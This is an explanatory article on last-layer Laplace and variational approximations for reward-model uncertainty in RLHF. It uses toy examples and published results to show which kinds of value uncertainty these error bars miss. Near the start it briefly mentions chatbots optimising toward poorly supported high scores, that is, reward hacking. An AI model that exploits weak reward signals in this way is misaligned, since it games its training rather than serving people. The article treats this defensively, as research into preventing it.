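# Which kinds of value uncertainty last-layer approximations cannot see

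## How does a last-layer approximation put error bars on a value judgement?

A value model is a neural network that scores how good, acceptable or preferred an action or answer is. The most common kind is the reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. They then train a chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

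A score alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Two answers can both score 0.8 even if annotators compared thousands of answers like the first and none like the second. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing uncertainty estimates on reward models, lists the main practical reasons to put an error bar on each score. Developers can use the error bars to ask annotators about the most informative pairs, and to stop a chatbot from optimizing for high scores that rest on very little evidence.

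Last-layer approximations put error bars on a value judgement by treating the network's final layer as uncertain and everything before it as certain. They need less computation than most other methods, but people disagree about how much uncertainty about values they miss.

### From comparisons to a score

Suppose someone plans to give away a jumper that a friend gave them for their birthday, and asks a chatbot whether it is all right to tell the friend they love it. One possible answer is to tell the white lie, because the friend's feelings matter more than the jumper. Another is to tell the truth kindly. A value model has to score each answer.

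It does so in two stages. The backbone, meaning all the layers before the last, takes in the question together with one answer and computes a list of numbers z, the features. Developers usually take the backbone from a pretrained language model, and often they freeze it, which means that they leave its weights alone while they train the rest. The head is a single layer with one weight per feature, and the score is a weighted sum:

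r = w·z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

In *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues (2024) built a model of this kind for deciding whether to publish a user's comment. They replaced the layer that a language model uses to pick its next word with a linear layer that predicts the reward of each action. In their example, publishing a toxic comment brings a large negative reward, while hiding a comment brings a neutral one.

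Hardly anyone could say whether the white lie deserves a 0.4 or a 1.2, but most people can say which of the two answers they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects such choices to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the honest answer scores 1.2 and the white lie 0.4, the predicted probability that an annotator picks honesty is σ(0.8), about 69 per cent. The training loss for one comparison is −log of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, which is 0.37 if the annotator picked honesty and 1.17 if they picked the white lie. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss small. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change any prediction.

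With a linear head, the difference between two scores is w·d, where d = z⁺ − z⁻ is the preferred answer's feature vector minus the rejected answer's. If the backbone is frozen, the head is trained only on these differences and the annotators' choices.

### From a score to an error bar

Ordinary training produces one best set of head weights. The Laplace approximation then estimates how far those weights could move before they fit the comparisons noticeably worse. The derivation below follows *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021), with the head of a reward model in place of a general network.

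It starts from a prior: before any comparison comes in, each head weight has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The negative logarithm of that prior is (λ/2)‖w‖² plus a constant. Engineers know the same expression as weight decay, the penalty that they add to keep weights small, so an ordinary training run already contains the prior. Adding the losses of all the comparisons gives

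L(w) = Σᵢ −log σ(w·dᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The weights that minimise L are the best fit, ŵ. Up to a constant factor, exp(−L(w)) is the posterior, the probability of each possible head given the comparisons. Its exact shape is awkward, so the method replaces L near ŵ with a parabola. The slope of L is zero at the minimum, which leaves only the curvature term:

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ)

The exponential of minus a parabola is a Gaussian, here with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. Where the loss curves steeply the Gaussian is narrow, and where the loss is nearly flat it is wide. Differentiating L twice gives the curvature matrix itself:

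H = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ + λI, with pᵢ = σ(ŵ·dᵢ)

Each outer product dᵢdᵢᵀ is a matrix that adds curvature along the direction in which the two answers of pair i differed. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) weights the pair. It peaks at 0.25 for a toss-up and falls towards zero for a pair that the model already separates with near certainty. Since r is linear in w, a Gaussian over the head gives a Gaussian over every score, with mean ŵ·z and standard deviation

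u(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

That standard deviation is the error bar. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the same posterior alongside a simpler description of uncertainty, in which the true head may lie anywhere in a ball of fixed radius around the fitted head ŵ. The Laplace version uses an ellipsoid instead, short in the directions the comparisons tested and long in the others.

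Suppose a toy model has only two features, one for how far an answer spares someone's feelings and one for how far it keeps a secret. (Real features seldom have such tidy meanings.) λ is 1, and there are 100 training pairs whose answers differ by one unit on the first feature and not at all on the second, each with a factor of 0.2. H is then diagonal with entries 21 and 1. An answer with features (1, 0) gets an error bar of √(1/21), about 0.22. An answer with features (0, 1) gets an error bar of 1, the same as under the prior, because the comparisons provide no information about the weight on secrets.

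So the error bar is large when training pairs seldom differed along the direction of an answer's features, and small when many did, especially if those pairs were close calls. The error bar, u, also depends on the length of the feature vector and can never exceed ‖z‖/√λ. An answer affects it only through its features, so if a question about secrets happened to produce the features (1, 0), its error bar would also be 0.22, however new the question was.

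*RewardUQ* implements the formula except that it leaves out the factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). These depend on the current weights, so keeping them would mean recomputing the whole sum whenever new comparisons change ŵ. Without them, each new pair just adds one outer product. In the toy case, leaving them out raises the first entry of H from 21 to 101 and shrinks the error bar from 0.22 to 0.10. An overall change of scale does little harm, because *RewardUQ* reports the interval r ± βu and β is adjustable. But leaving out the factors also makes a toss-up count the same as a pair that the model separates at 99 per cent, instead of about 25 times as much, and this is harder to correct.

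### Missing evidence and real disagreement

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation in the labels themselves and remains however many are collected. If six people in ten favour honesty about the jumper and four favour the white lie, collecting more comparisons will measure that split more precisely but won't remove it.

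The Bradley–Terry model represents all disagreement between annotators through the function σ. It assumes that the underlying score has a fixed true value, so any doubt about that value is epistemic. The formula for H reflects this, since the annotators' choices enter it only through ŵ. If a hundred annotators split evenly over pairs of the same kind, the factor for those pairs is at its maximum and the error bar is as narrow as a hundred comparisons can make it. A small u beside a predicted probability of 50 per cent therefore indicates a well-established tie, not moral consensus.

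Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, however, call the division between the two kinds a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model class and the features. Suppose that people's verdicts on the white lie depend on whether the friend asked for an honest opinion, but the features don't record whether she did. The verdicts will then seem to differ at random, and the last-layer calculation will attribute the disagreement to σ, although better features would have explained it.

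The main alternative for estimating epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble of several separate models, usually from different random starting points, and use their disagreement as the estimate. Gillis and Trappenberg's survey treats ensembles of whole networks as the standard for judging other methods. Ensembles also take a lot of compute, since they commonly have five members and each needs its own training run.

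### Why stop at the last layer?

The first reason to approximate only the last layer is to save computation. The curvature matrix has one row and one column for every uncertain weight, so its size grows with the square of their number. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses a reward model based on Pythia-70M, a small open language model with roughly 70 million weights. The reward model's head has about 512 weights, so a matrix for the head has some 262,000 entries, while one for the whole network would have about 5 × 10¹⁵. The paper also mentions that the full matrix may be indefinite, which means that the loss curves downwards in some directions and no valid Gaussian fits it. A linear head on fixed features avoids this problem because, with λ above zero, its loss curves upwards everywhere and has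 a single minimum.

Approximations to the full matrix exist, but they slow down prediction. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) timed several of them on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Predictions for the test set took 1.2 seconds with the plain network and 1.7 seconds with last-layer Laplace. A Kronecker-factored version, which compresses the curvature of every layer into products of smaller matrices, took 151 seconds.

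The second reason is convenience. Last-layer Laplace needs no retraining, so a developer can add it to a finished network, even one downloaded from the internet, given data on which to compute the curvature. It leaves the fitted scores unchanged, and therefore the ranking of answers by score. Daxberger and colleagues made the last-layer version the default in their software library. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) adds some theoretical support, as it found no regime in which the last-layer version worsens model fit, although its analysis concerns randomly initialised networks.

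A close relative, the variational Bayesian last layer, comes from Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*. Instead of measuring curvature after training, it learns the mean and covariance of the head's weights by gradient descent, maximising a lower bound on the probability of the training data. For a model that predicts a number, the variance of a prediction is zᵀSz + Σ. The learned covariance S does the job of H⁻¹, and Σ is the noise in the labels, so the two terms are the epistemic and the aleatoric part. Developers can train this layer together with the backbone or fit it afterwards on frozen features. In the first case the features adapt to the uncertain head, but at prediction time both procedures still use one fixed set of features. (Harrison and colleagues also describe a third version, which makes the features uncertain too and so leaves the last-layer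 family.)

Gillis and Trappenberg name two limitations of last-layer Laplace. The first is that it assumes a posterior with a single peak, which does little harm because the assumption is true for a linear head on fixed features. The second is that it ignores epistemic uncertainty in the features, and no improvement to the Gaussian over the head can fix that.

### Confidence far from the training data

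An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source than the training data. It is near OOD if it resembles that data and far OOD if it is plainly different. An OOD detector is any score that should be higher for such inputs, such as the size of an error bar or the lack of confidence in a prediction. Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random OOD input above a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

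The best-known theoretical argument for last-layer methods concerns inputs far from the training data. It applies to ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative sums and pass positive sums on unchanged. These networks are piecewise linear, so scaling up an input eventually moves it into a region where the output changes linearly, and further scaling keeps it there. Earlier work had proved that, for almost any input, the confidence of a plain ReLU classifier then approaches 100 per cent.

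Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian over the last layer keeps the limit below 100 per cent. Averaging the predicted probability over the Gaussian gives approximately

p ≈ σ( ŵ·z / √(1 + (π/8)u²) )

As the input grows, the numerator and u both grow in proportion to it, so the fraction and the confidence level off. Without u, the fraction would keep growing. The confidence's limit is at most σ(‖ŵ‖/√(πs/8)), where s is the Gaussian's smallest variance in any direction.

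The theorem covers classifiers with two classes, fixed features and inputs scaled towards infinity, and even there its guarantee can be very weak. With ‖ŵ‖ = 5 and s = 0.1, the bound allows a confidence within one part in ten billion of certainty. More data can weaken the bound further, because s comes from the direction that the training set covered best. In a follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) conceded that such networks can remain overconfident far from the data. The confidence approaches a constant below one, which may be far from one half. For it to approach one half, the variance has to grow faster than the square of the distance, so they added a random function whose variance grows with the cube.

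In the first paper's experiments, last-layer Laplace succeeded on CIFAR-10 but failed on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the plain network had an average confidence of 98.9 per cent on images of pure noise scaled up a hundredfold. Last-layer Laplace reduced this to 50.6 per cent, close to the ideal of 50. With all ten classes and noise scaled two-thousandfold, its confidence on CIFAR-10 was 17.4 per cent, against an ideal of 10, and it beat the methods that cover all layers. On MNIST, it stayed 99.9 per cent confident on the noise. Its AUROC was 0.096, far worse than chance, because it was nearly always more confident on noise than on real digits. The Kronecker-factored method on all layers reached 0.973. The MNIST result does not contradict the theorem, which covers only two classes, but it shows that the guarantee cannot be relied on with more classes.

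Moral questions in text are even further from the case of an input multiplied by two thousand. Language models also normalise their features shortly before the head, which limits the length of the feature vector z and therefore the size of u. An unfamiliar question is more likely to use ordinary words and produce features of ordinary length. In the worst case, called feature collapse, those features nearly coincide with the features of familiar questions, and the error bar stays small.

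### Good calibration on familiar questions

Developers more often check something less exotic than behaviour at infinity. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies: among all the comparisons to which it gives 80 per cent, annotators should agree with it about 80 per cent of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses this into one number. It sorts predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, with fuller bins counting for more:

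ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |observedₘ − statedₘ|

A low ECE is useful, but a model that has one can still be badly overconfident on rare subjects, because ECE is an average over the whole test set. Suppose 50 of 10,000 test comparisons concern whether to break a promise to someone who has since died. The model gives 95 per cent to its preferred answer in all 50 but is right in only half of them, which is no better than guessing. These comparisons add at most 0.005 × 0.45, or about 0.002, to the ECE, and they may add nothing if other predictions in the same bin are underconfident. *RewardUQ* accepted settings with an ECE of up to 0.05 when it tuned its models. A model could meet that threshold while being certain and wrong on one comparison in twenty, if it were perfectly calibrated on the rest.

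A model can have a low ECE without predicting preferences any better than chance. If the test set includes every pair in both orders, as it does in *RewardUQ*, a model that assigns 50 per cent to every pair has an ECE of zero.

The difficulty is more basic for new kinds of input, because a test set from the same source as the training data contains none of them, so the model's confidence about them doesn't affect the average. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly describe calibration on familiar data as a weak predictor of behaviour once the data change. In their noise experiments, Kristiadi and colleagues tested temperature scaling alongside the Bayesian methods. Temperature scaling divides a network's outputs by a single number chosen to fit its confidence to held-out familiar examples. On two-class CIFAR-10, it lowered the average confidence on real photographs from 96.3 to 90.5 per cent,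 but the same network was still 97.6 per cent confident on the scaled noise.

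## Which kinds of value uncertainty does that calculation leave out?

Suppose a reward model scores two answers in a kind of situation that its training data left out. A friend has told someone a secret, and the friend's sister now asks about it. One answer keeps the secret and the other reveals it. There are at least five reasons to doubt the model's scores, and the error bar u reliably reflects only one of them.

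| Source of doubt | Example | Does u respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little feedback about a feature the model has | One feature marks secrecy, but few training pairs differed in it | Yes |
| Doubt about which features training should have produced | Another backbone would have fitted the same comparisons and judged the secret differently | No, unless the features include both alternatives |
| A morally relevant distinction that the features do not make | The features are the same whether or not the friend asked for secrecy | No |
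| Disagreement between people | Half of the annotators would tell the sister | No, it goes into the predicted probability |
| Doubt about the target itself | Annotators' choices may not express what they value, or may rest on a mistaken moral view | No |

Classifying uncertainty by its source avoids some confusion over terms. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) collects published definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and finds that some contradict each other. It recommends describing uncertainty by its sources and by the tasks that need an estimate, instead of dividing it strictly into two types.

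### One set of features out of many

Let φ stand for the feature map, the function by which the backbone turns a question and an answer into the feature vector z. A different pretrained model, random start or fine-tuning set would have produced a different φ. Given a probability distribution over the possible feature maps, a standard identity called the law of total variance splits the uncertainty about a score r into two parts:

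Var(r) = E_φ[Var(r | φ)] + Var_φ(E[r | φ])

The total variance is the variance given a feature map, averaged over possible feature maps, plus the variance of the mean prediction across those maps. A last-layer approximation estimates Var(r | φ) only for the feature map that training produced, so it replaces the average with a single sample and omits the variance across feature maps.

Suppose two feature maps are equally probable and fit the training comparisons equally well. With the first map, the model scores keeping the secret 1.2 higher than revealing it, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With the second, it scores revealing the secret 0.4 higher, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average variance given the features is (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05. The mean differences, 1.2 and −0.4, each lie 0.8 from their midpoint, so the variance between them is 0.64. The total variance is 0.69, so the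 standard deviation is 0.83. A developer whose training run produced the first map would see a standard deviation of 0.1.

The same identity applies to other sources of variation. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in the position paper *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, split the variance of a prediction into a part from the choice of training set and a part from randomness in the training procedure, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. On a synthetic problem, where they could draw new training sets, they trained 200 models, on 20 datasets with 10 starting points each, and used the spread as a reference. An ensemble of ten networks trained on one dataset captured only the variance from the procedure. The other methods they compared also gave estimates below the reference, and they advise treating any estimate of epistemic uncertainty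 as a lower bound.

According to *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues, 2026), a classifier with a variational Bayesian last layer can express uncertainty only about boundaries that are linear in the learned features. If the correct boundary between secrets that people should keep and secrets that they should reveal is curved in feature space, the posterior over the last layer assigns it no probability.

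The one exception, which is important in practice, is that a last-layer approximation can represent uncertainty about which feature matters if the backbone supplies both. Suppose that in all 100 training pairs the preferred answer was both more honest and more polite, by one unit each, and that honesty and politeness each have a feature. Nobody can tell from those pairs which of the two the annotators cared about. With λ = 1 and every pair counted equally, H has 101 on its diagonal and 100 elsewhere. An honest, polite answer (1, 1) gets an error bar of 0.10, but an honest, rude one (1, 0) gets 0.71. If the backbone had kept only politeness, the honest, rude answer's single feature would be 0, and its error bar would be zero.

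### Four cases in a model with two features

The toy model with one feature for sparing feelings and one for keeping secrets makes the gaps easy to see. With λ = 1 and its 100 comparisons about feelings counted equally, H = diag(101, 1), so

u(z) = √(z₁²/101 + z₂²)

| Case | Features | Error bar |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar question about feelings | (1, 0) | 0.10 |
| A secret that has its own feature | (0, 1) | 1.00 |
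| A secret that the backbone represents as a question about feelings | (1, 0) | 0.10 |
| A secret with weak features | (0, 0.05) | 0.05 |

When the secret's features are (1, 0), it has the same features as the familiar question, so neither changing λ nor adding more comparisons about feelings can separate the two.

Some corrections for the earlier layers have the same limit. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the output would change if each earlier weight moved slightly, and approximates those sensitivities as a linear function Az of the last-layer features z. This enlarges the head's prior covariance from I to I + AᵀA. For models that predict a number, the paper proves that the corrected variance is never smaller than the ordinary last-layer variance. But the corrected variance depends on an input only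 through z. If the correction quadrupled the prior variance in the toy model, the secret with its own feature would get an error bar of 2.0, while the secret at (1, 0) would stay at 0.10.

The weak secret gets a smaller error bar than the familiar question, although the model has had no feedback about secrets. A feature vector (0, a) has an error bar of a, so this happens whenever a is below about 0.1. More data about feelings would reverse the order, but the weak secret's error bar would stay small. After 10,000 comparisons, the familiar case would have an error bar of 0.01 and the weak secret would still have one of only 0.05. In effect, the calculation assumes that something with such a small feature can hardly affect the score, which is false if secrets matter a great deal but the backbone represents them faintly.

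Normalising the features only partly helps. If the backbone scales every vector to length 1, a question whose secret registers faintly can no longer appear as (0, 0.05), but it can appear as roughly (0.999, 0.05), as if it were mostly about feelings. Its error bar is then 0.11, compared with 0.10 for a familiar question.

Uncertainty can also disappear when the model compares two answers. Both answers to the sister respond to a question about a secret, so both may have the secrecy feature. Suppose their feature vectors are (1, 1) and (0, 1). Each score has an error bar of about 1.0, but the difference between the vectors is (1, 0), so the secrecy component cancels and the comparison has an error bar of 0.10. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from each score wouldn't change the ranking either, because the two penalties are nearly equal.

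The cancellation is right only if secrecy adds the same amount to both scores, rather than changing how much sparing someone's feelings should count. Such interactions are surely common in ethics, and a linear head can represent one only if the backbone provides a feature for it. With a third feature equal to the product of the other two, the answers become (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0), their difference is (1, 0, 1), and the error bar on the comparison rises to 1.0.

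### How a new case comes to look familiar

The secret that lands on (1, 0) is an example of feature collapse. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied it in networks whose head is a Gaussian process, a model that can become less certain as an input's features move away from those of the training data. In a toy problem with two clusters of points in a plane, an unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a line. A point from an unrelated part of the plane landed on one of the clusters, where the head is confident.

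They also explained why training encourages this. The objective for such a network contains a term for fitting the data and a penalty, log|K + σ²I|, where K is the matrix of similarities between training inputs and σ² is the label noise. Once the fit stops improving, training can still lower the loss by shrinking the determinant, which happens when feature vectors line up. The proof covers backbones trained jointly with a Gaussian process. Reward training doesn't change a frozen backbone's features, so this pressure doesn't apply there, but pretraining may already have given two kinds of situation similar features.

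In one of their experiments, a network learned to classify CIFAR-10 photographs and then had to tell them apart from the house-number images in SVHN. It classified 93.6 per cent of the photographs correctly, but its AUROC for detecting the house numbers was 0.498, which is chance. A version whose features had to roughly preserve distances between inputs reached 0.959. For a second method, the AUROC rose from 0.876 to 0.958. These comparisons don't isolate the constraint's effect, because the constrained versions also used a different network architecture. But they show that a model can be accurate on familiar inputs while its features provide no usable sign that an input is new.

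Ordinary training can also discard information, even without a Gaussian process. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both usually within a few units of zero. The label depends only on the sign of x₁, apart from occasional noise. The best classifier ignores x₂, so a network can drop it from its features without losing accuracy. The features then don't show that an input of (1, 1000) is unusual. Similarly, if no training comparison ever depended on whether someone had promised secrecy, fine-tuning a backbone on those comparisons gives it no reason to keep that fact in its features.

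*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes that small learned weights mute some features, which helps to tell known classes apart but discards information that would separate known from unknown ones. Its image detector works better when it uses the features both before and after this muting. Last-layer Laplace has an advantage over the bare score because u depends on z before the head's weights multiply it, so a feature with a weight near zero can widen the error bar even though it hardly affects the score. But u cannot reflect information that never reaches z. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that anomaly detectors which rely only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose novelty the pretrained encoding captures poorly.

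It is less clear whether new inputs tend to have weak features, like the secret at (0, 0.05). *DAVIS* (2026), a detector of OOD inputs, relies on the observation that familiar inputs activate a well-trained network more strongly, with a higher mean, standard deviation and maximum in most feature dimensions. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found the opposite for some natural images. Photographs from NINCO, an OOD collection, produced longer feature vectors than ImageNet, the familiar data. When it artificially scaled the OOD features to about half their length, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far features lie from those of the training classes, accepted every OOD image as familiar. In last-layer Laplace, halving the features halves the error bar. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the network and the data, and evidence from photographs can't establish it for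 moral questions in text.

### Missing distinctions and disagreement

A missing distinction can also look like disagreement between people, as when the features don't record whether the friend asked for an honest opinion about the jumper. Suppose she asked in half of the training cases, and 90 per cent of annotators favour honesty when she asked, compared with 30 per cent when she didn't. Over 1,000 comparisons, 60 per cent of the judgements favour honesty, so the model predicts 60 per cent for every case.

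The last-layer error bar makes this prediction look reliable. If the two answers always differ by one unit on one feature, each comparison adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to H, so 1,000 comparisons with λ = 1 give H = 241. The error bar on the score difference is then 0.064, and two error bars either side of the prediction give a range of 57 to 63 per cent. The true figures are 90 and 30 per cent, but a further million comparisons would only narrow the range around 60.

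Jiménez and colleagues describe a general pattern in which the estimate of label noise absorbs a model's systematic error, making the aleatoric part too large and the epistemic part too small. In their synthetic problem, one region had almost no noise but a function that was hard to learn. An ensemble failed to fit the function there and estimated substantial noise, while its members disagreed little. The cause was regularisation, the pressure that keeps a network simple, rather than a missing input, but in both cases the model's ignorance is mistaken for randomness.

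Real disagreement between people narrows u, so anyone who reads u directly as a measure of moral controversy gets it backwards. Suppose that 100 annotators judge the same two answers. If they split evenly, the score difference is 0 and its error bar is 0.20. If 99 of them choose honesty, the fitted difference is about 3.1 and its error bar is 0.45. The second error bar is wider because, when almost everyone agrees, their choices provide little information about whether the true difference is 3 or 4. The order reverses when the scores are converted to probabilities. Two error bars either side then give a range of 90 to 98 per cent for the near-unanimous case and 40 to 60 per cent for the tie.

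Models that predict a number can give noisy labels less weight. *CLAPS* (2025), for example, combines a last-layer posterior with weights based on a learned estimate of the noise in each observation. With this kind of weighting, disagreement widens the error bar instead of narrowing it.

Neither approach shows what the disagreement consists of. A 50 per cent split could mean that every annotator is torn, or that half of them firmly believe in honesty and half in kindness. The Bradley–Terry model with one score per answer makes the same prediction in both cases, although a chatbot might reasonably respond to them differently.

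### Hypotheses outside the model

Uncertainty about features and missing distinctions have a common cause, which Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) identify in the position paper *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*. Uncertainty over a model's predictions measures "disagreement among existing hypotheses, not ignorance about missing ones". In last-layer Laplace, the hypotheses are the possible heads on one feature map. If they all give the secret nearly the same score, the error bar is small, even if no head on that feature map can express the correct judgement.

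They propose to estimate a further quantity, domain uncertainty, which concerns how plausible an input x is given the training data D. Multiplying it by the ordinary prediction gives the joint probability of an input and its label:

p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) · p(y | x, D)

In their experiment, five networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified a mixture of 80 per cent photographs and 20 per cent house numbers. Epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher for the house numbers. When the researchers discarded the images each criterion rated most doubtful and measured accuracy on the rest, epistemic uncertainty performed worst. Weighting the prediction by the true input density worked best, but that density would not be available in practice, so the result is an upper bound on what the proposal could achieve.

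Aldomà and colleagues discuss how hard it is to estimate densities over images or text. Earlier researchers had found generative models that assigned higher probability to OOD images than to familiar ones. Values add a second difficulty, because a morally new question can be phrased in ordinary language. "Should I tell my friend's sister?" is plausible under almost any model of English, so its probability as text is little evidence of whether the annotators ever judged a case like it.

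### Doubt about the target

The remaining source of doubt is whether annotators' choices reflect what is right, which would be uncertain even with a perfect backbone and unlimited comparisons. Annotators may choose the answer that sounds most confident, or the one they think they ought to prefer. They may also express their values accurately and still be wrong about what is right.

Charlie Steiner, an independent writer on how AI could learn human values, argued in *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)* (2023) that uncertainty about values fits neither of the standard categories, aleatoric and epistemic. A model learns aleatoric uncertainty from variation in its data, but nobody has true labels for human values. A developer might find a feature inside the network that seems to correspond to human values, but its variation over a training set isn't the uncertainty anyone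 wants to measure.

Steiner thinks epistemic uncertainty comes closer. But as researchers use the term, it reflects how much the answers from different training runs disagree. That leaves out doubt about whether the training procedure, or the method for finding the feature, was the right one. Steiner suggests thinking of this as a communication problem, in which people try to convey something to an AI through its architecture and data, and the AI should be uncertain about how to interpret it.

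One reply is that part of this doubt is ordinary uncertainty over a longer list of training procedures. The variance can be split across procedures just as it can across feature maps. Suppose one group of annotators answers "Which reply do you prefer?" and another answers "Which reply would a good friend give?" A model trained on the first group's answers favours the white lie by 0.8, and one trained on the second group's favours honesty by 0.8, each with an error bar of 0.05. If both procedures are equally credible, the standard deviation of the combined prediction is 0.80, nearly all of it from the choice of question. Steiner allows for something like this, and speculates that a suitably designed game could reward an AI for considering diverse interpretations of human concepts, so that the standard categories would cover the uncertainty within the game.

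The reply works for procedures that someone has thought to include. It doesn't determine which procedures to include or how much weight to give each, and those choices are partly value judgements. Random starting weights have an agreed distribution because a programmer chose one, but there is no comparable distribution over possible questions for annotators or over the people who could answer them.

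Collecting more data of the same kind also cannot reduce every doubt about the target. *Moral uncertainty*, an entry on the forum LessWrong last edited in 2025, describes an agent that is uncertain about its own utility function, which ranks outcomes for it. The agent might value cake at 8 units if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at 10 if he did not, which would give it a reason to study history. But if the value depended on a coin toss inside a sealed box that has since been blown up, the agent would behave as though it had one fixed utility function. The entry concludes that moral uncertainty must be resolvable by some conceivable observation to function as uncertainty.

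Evidence other than more labels could resolve some doubts about what the labels measure. If annotators choose honest answers only because they want to look honest, more comparisons under the same conditions will follow the same pattern. Watching what they do when nobody is checking might reveal their motive. The last-layer error bar still shrinks with every comparison, because H grows with the number of pairs and contains no term for what the labels measure.

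Philosophers use "moral uncertainty" for doubt about morality itself, as when someone knows the relevant facts but is unsure which moral theory is correct. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord consider what people should do in that position. Where theories measure value on a common scale, they recommend choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the sum of the values the theories assign to it, each multiplied by one's credence in that theory. Someone might have a credence of 0.7 in a theory that counts only feelings and rates the white lie 1 unit above honesty, and a credence of 0.3 in a theory that condemns lying and rates honesty 4 units above the lie. Honesty then has the higher expected choiceworthiness, by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5, although the more probable theory favours the lie. Other philosophers, including Elizabeth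 Harman and Brian Weatherson, deny that a person's moral uncertainty changes what they ought to do in this way.

The calculation depends on the common scale, which the theories themselves don't provide. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose rescaling theories to have equal variance when their units can't be compared, and using a voting rule when the theories only rank options. Combining reward models trained under different procedures raises the same problem. In a Bradley–Terry model, scores spread further apart when annotators choose more consistently, so a difference of 0.8 in one model need not represent the same strength of moral reason as a difference of 0.8 in another.

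A last-layer posterior can imitate a small part of this moral uncertainty. If one feature measures harm to feelings and another measures dishonesty, different heads correspond to different views about how to weigh the two. But the posterior narrows around whatever trade-off the annotators make. Their agreement is direct evidence about their own choices and, at best, indirect evidence about which moral theory is true. The formula for H does not distinguish between what annotators choose and which theory is true.

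## Does extending the calculation to the whole network help?

A last-layer approximation treats the features as certain, while full-network Laplace extends the uncertainty to the weights that produce them. Its error bars can therefore reflect some new situations that last-layer error bars can't, but the two methods performed about equally well in a large 2026 comparison.

### From features to gradients

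With a linear head, the score r = w·z changes in proportion to each head weight, which is what makes the last-layer error bar easy to compute. The earlier weights act through the network's nonlinear units, so full-network Laplace first replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around its trained weights θ̂:

r(x; θ) ≈ r(x; θ̂) + g(x)·(θ − θ̂)

Here g(x) is the gradient, a list with one entry per weight, which records how fast the score of input x changes as that weight moves. Since the approximation is linear in the weights, the last-layer formulas carry over with g in place of z. The curvature matrix H now has a row and a column for every weight in the network, and the error bar is

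u(x) = √(g(x)ᵀH⁻¹g(x))

The gradient with respect to the head's weights is the feature vector z. The full gradient therefore consists of z and a much longer part for the earlier layers, and two inputs with identical features can differ in that longer part. For the same λ, the full-network error bar is never smaller than the last-layer one. This follows from the law of total variance, because the full calculation also includes uncertainty about the earlier weights.

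A model with three weights shows what this can achieve. Let x₁ measure how far an answer spares someone's feelings, and let x₂ be 1 if the answer keeps a secret and 0 otherwise. The model has one feature:

z = tanh(a·x₁ + b·x₂), r = w·z

Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Suppose that no training comparison involved a secret, so x₂ was always 0. Then b had no effect on how well the model fitted the comparisons, and weight decay pulled it to 0. Suppose also that w, a and λ are all 1.

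Now the model scores an answer that keeps a secret, with x = (0.5, 1). Because b is 0, the feature is tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.46, the same as for the familiar input (0.5, 0), so both get the same last-layer error bar. But the derivative of the score with respect to b, w·x₂·(1 − tanh²(0.5)), is 0.79 for the new input and 0 for the familiar one. The comparisons provided no information about b, so its variance is still the prior's 1/λ = 1, and it adds 0.79² ≈ 0.62 to the variance of the new answer's score. If the comparisons leave almost no doubt about w and a, the full-network error bar is about 0.79 for the new answer and near zero for the familiar one.

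### Where the full calculation is confident too

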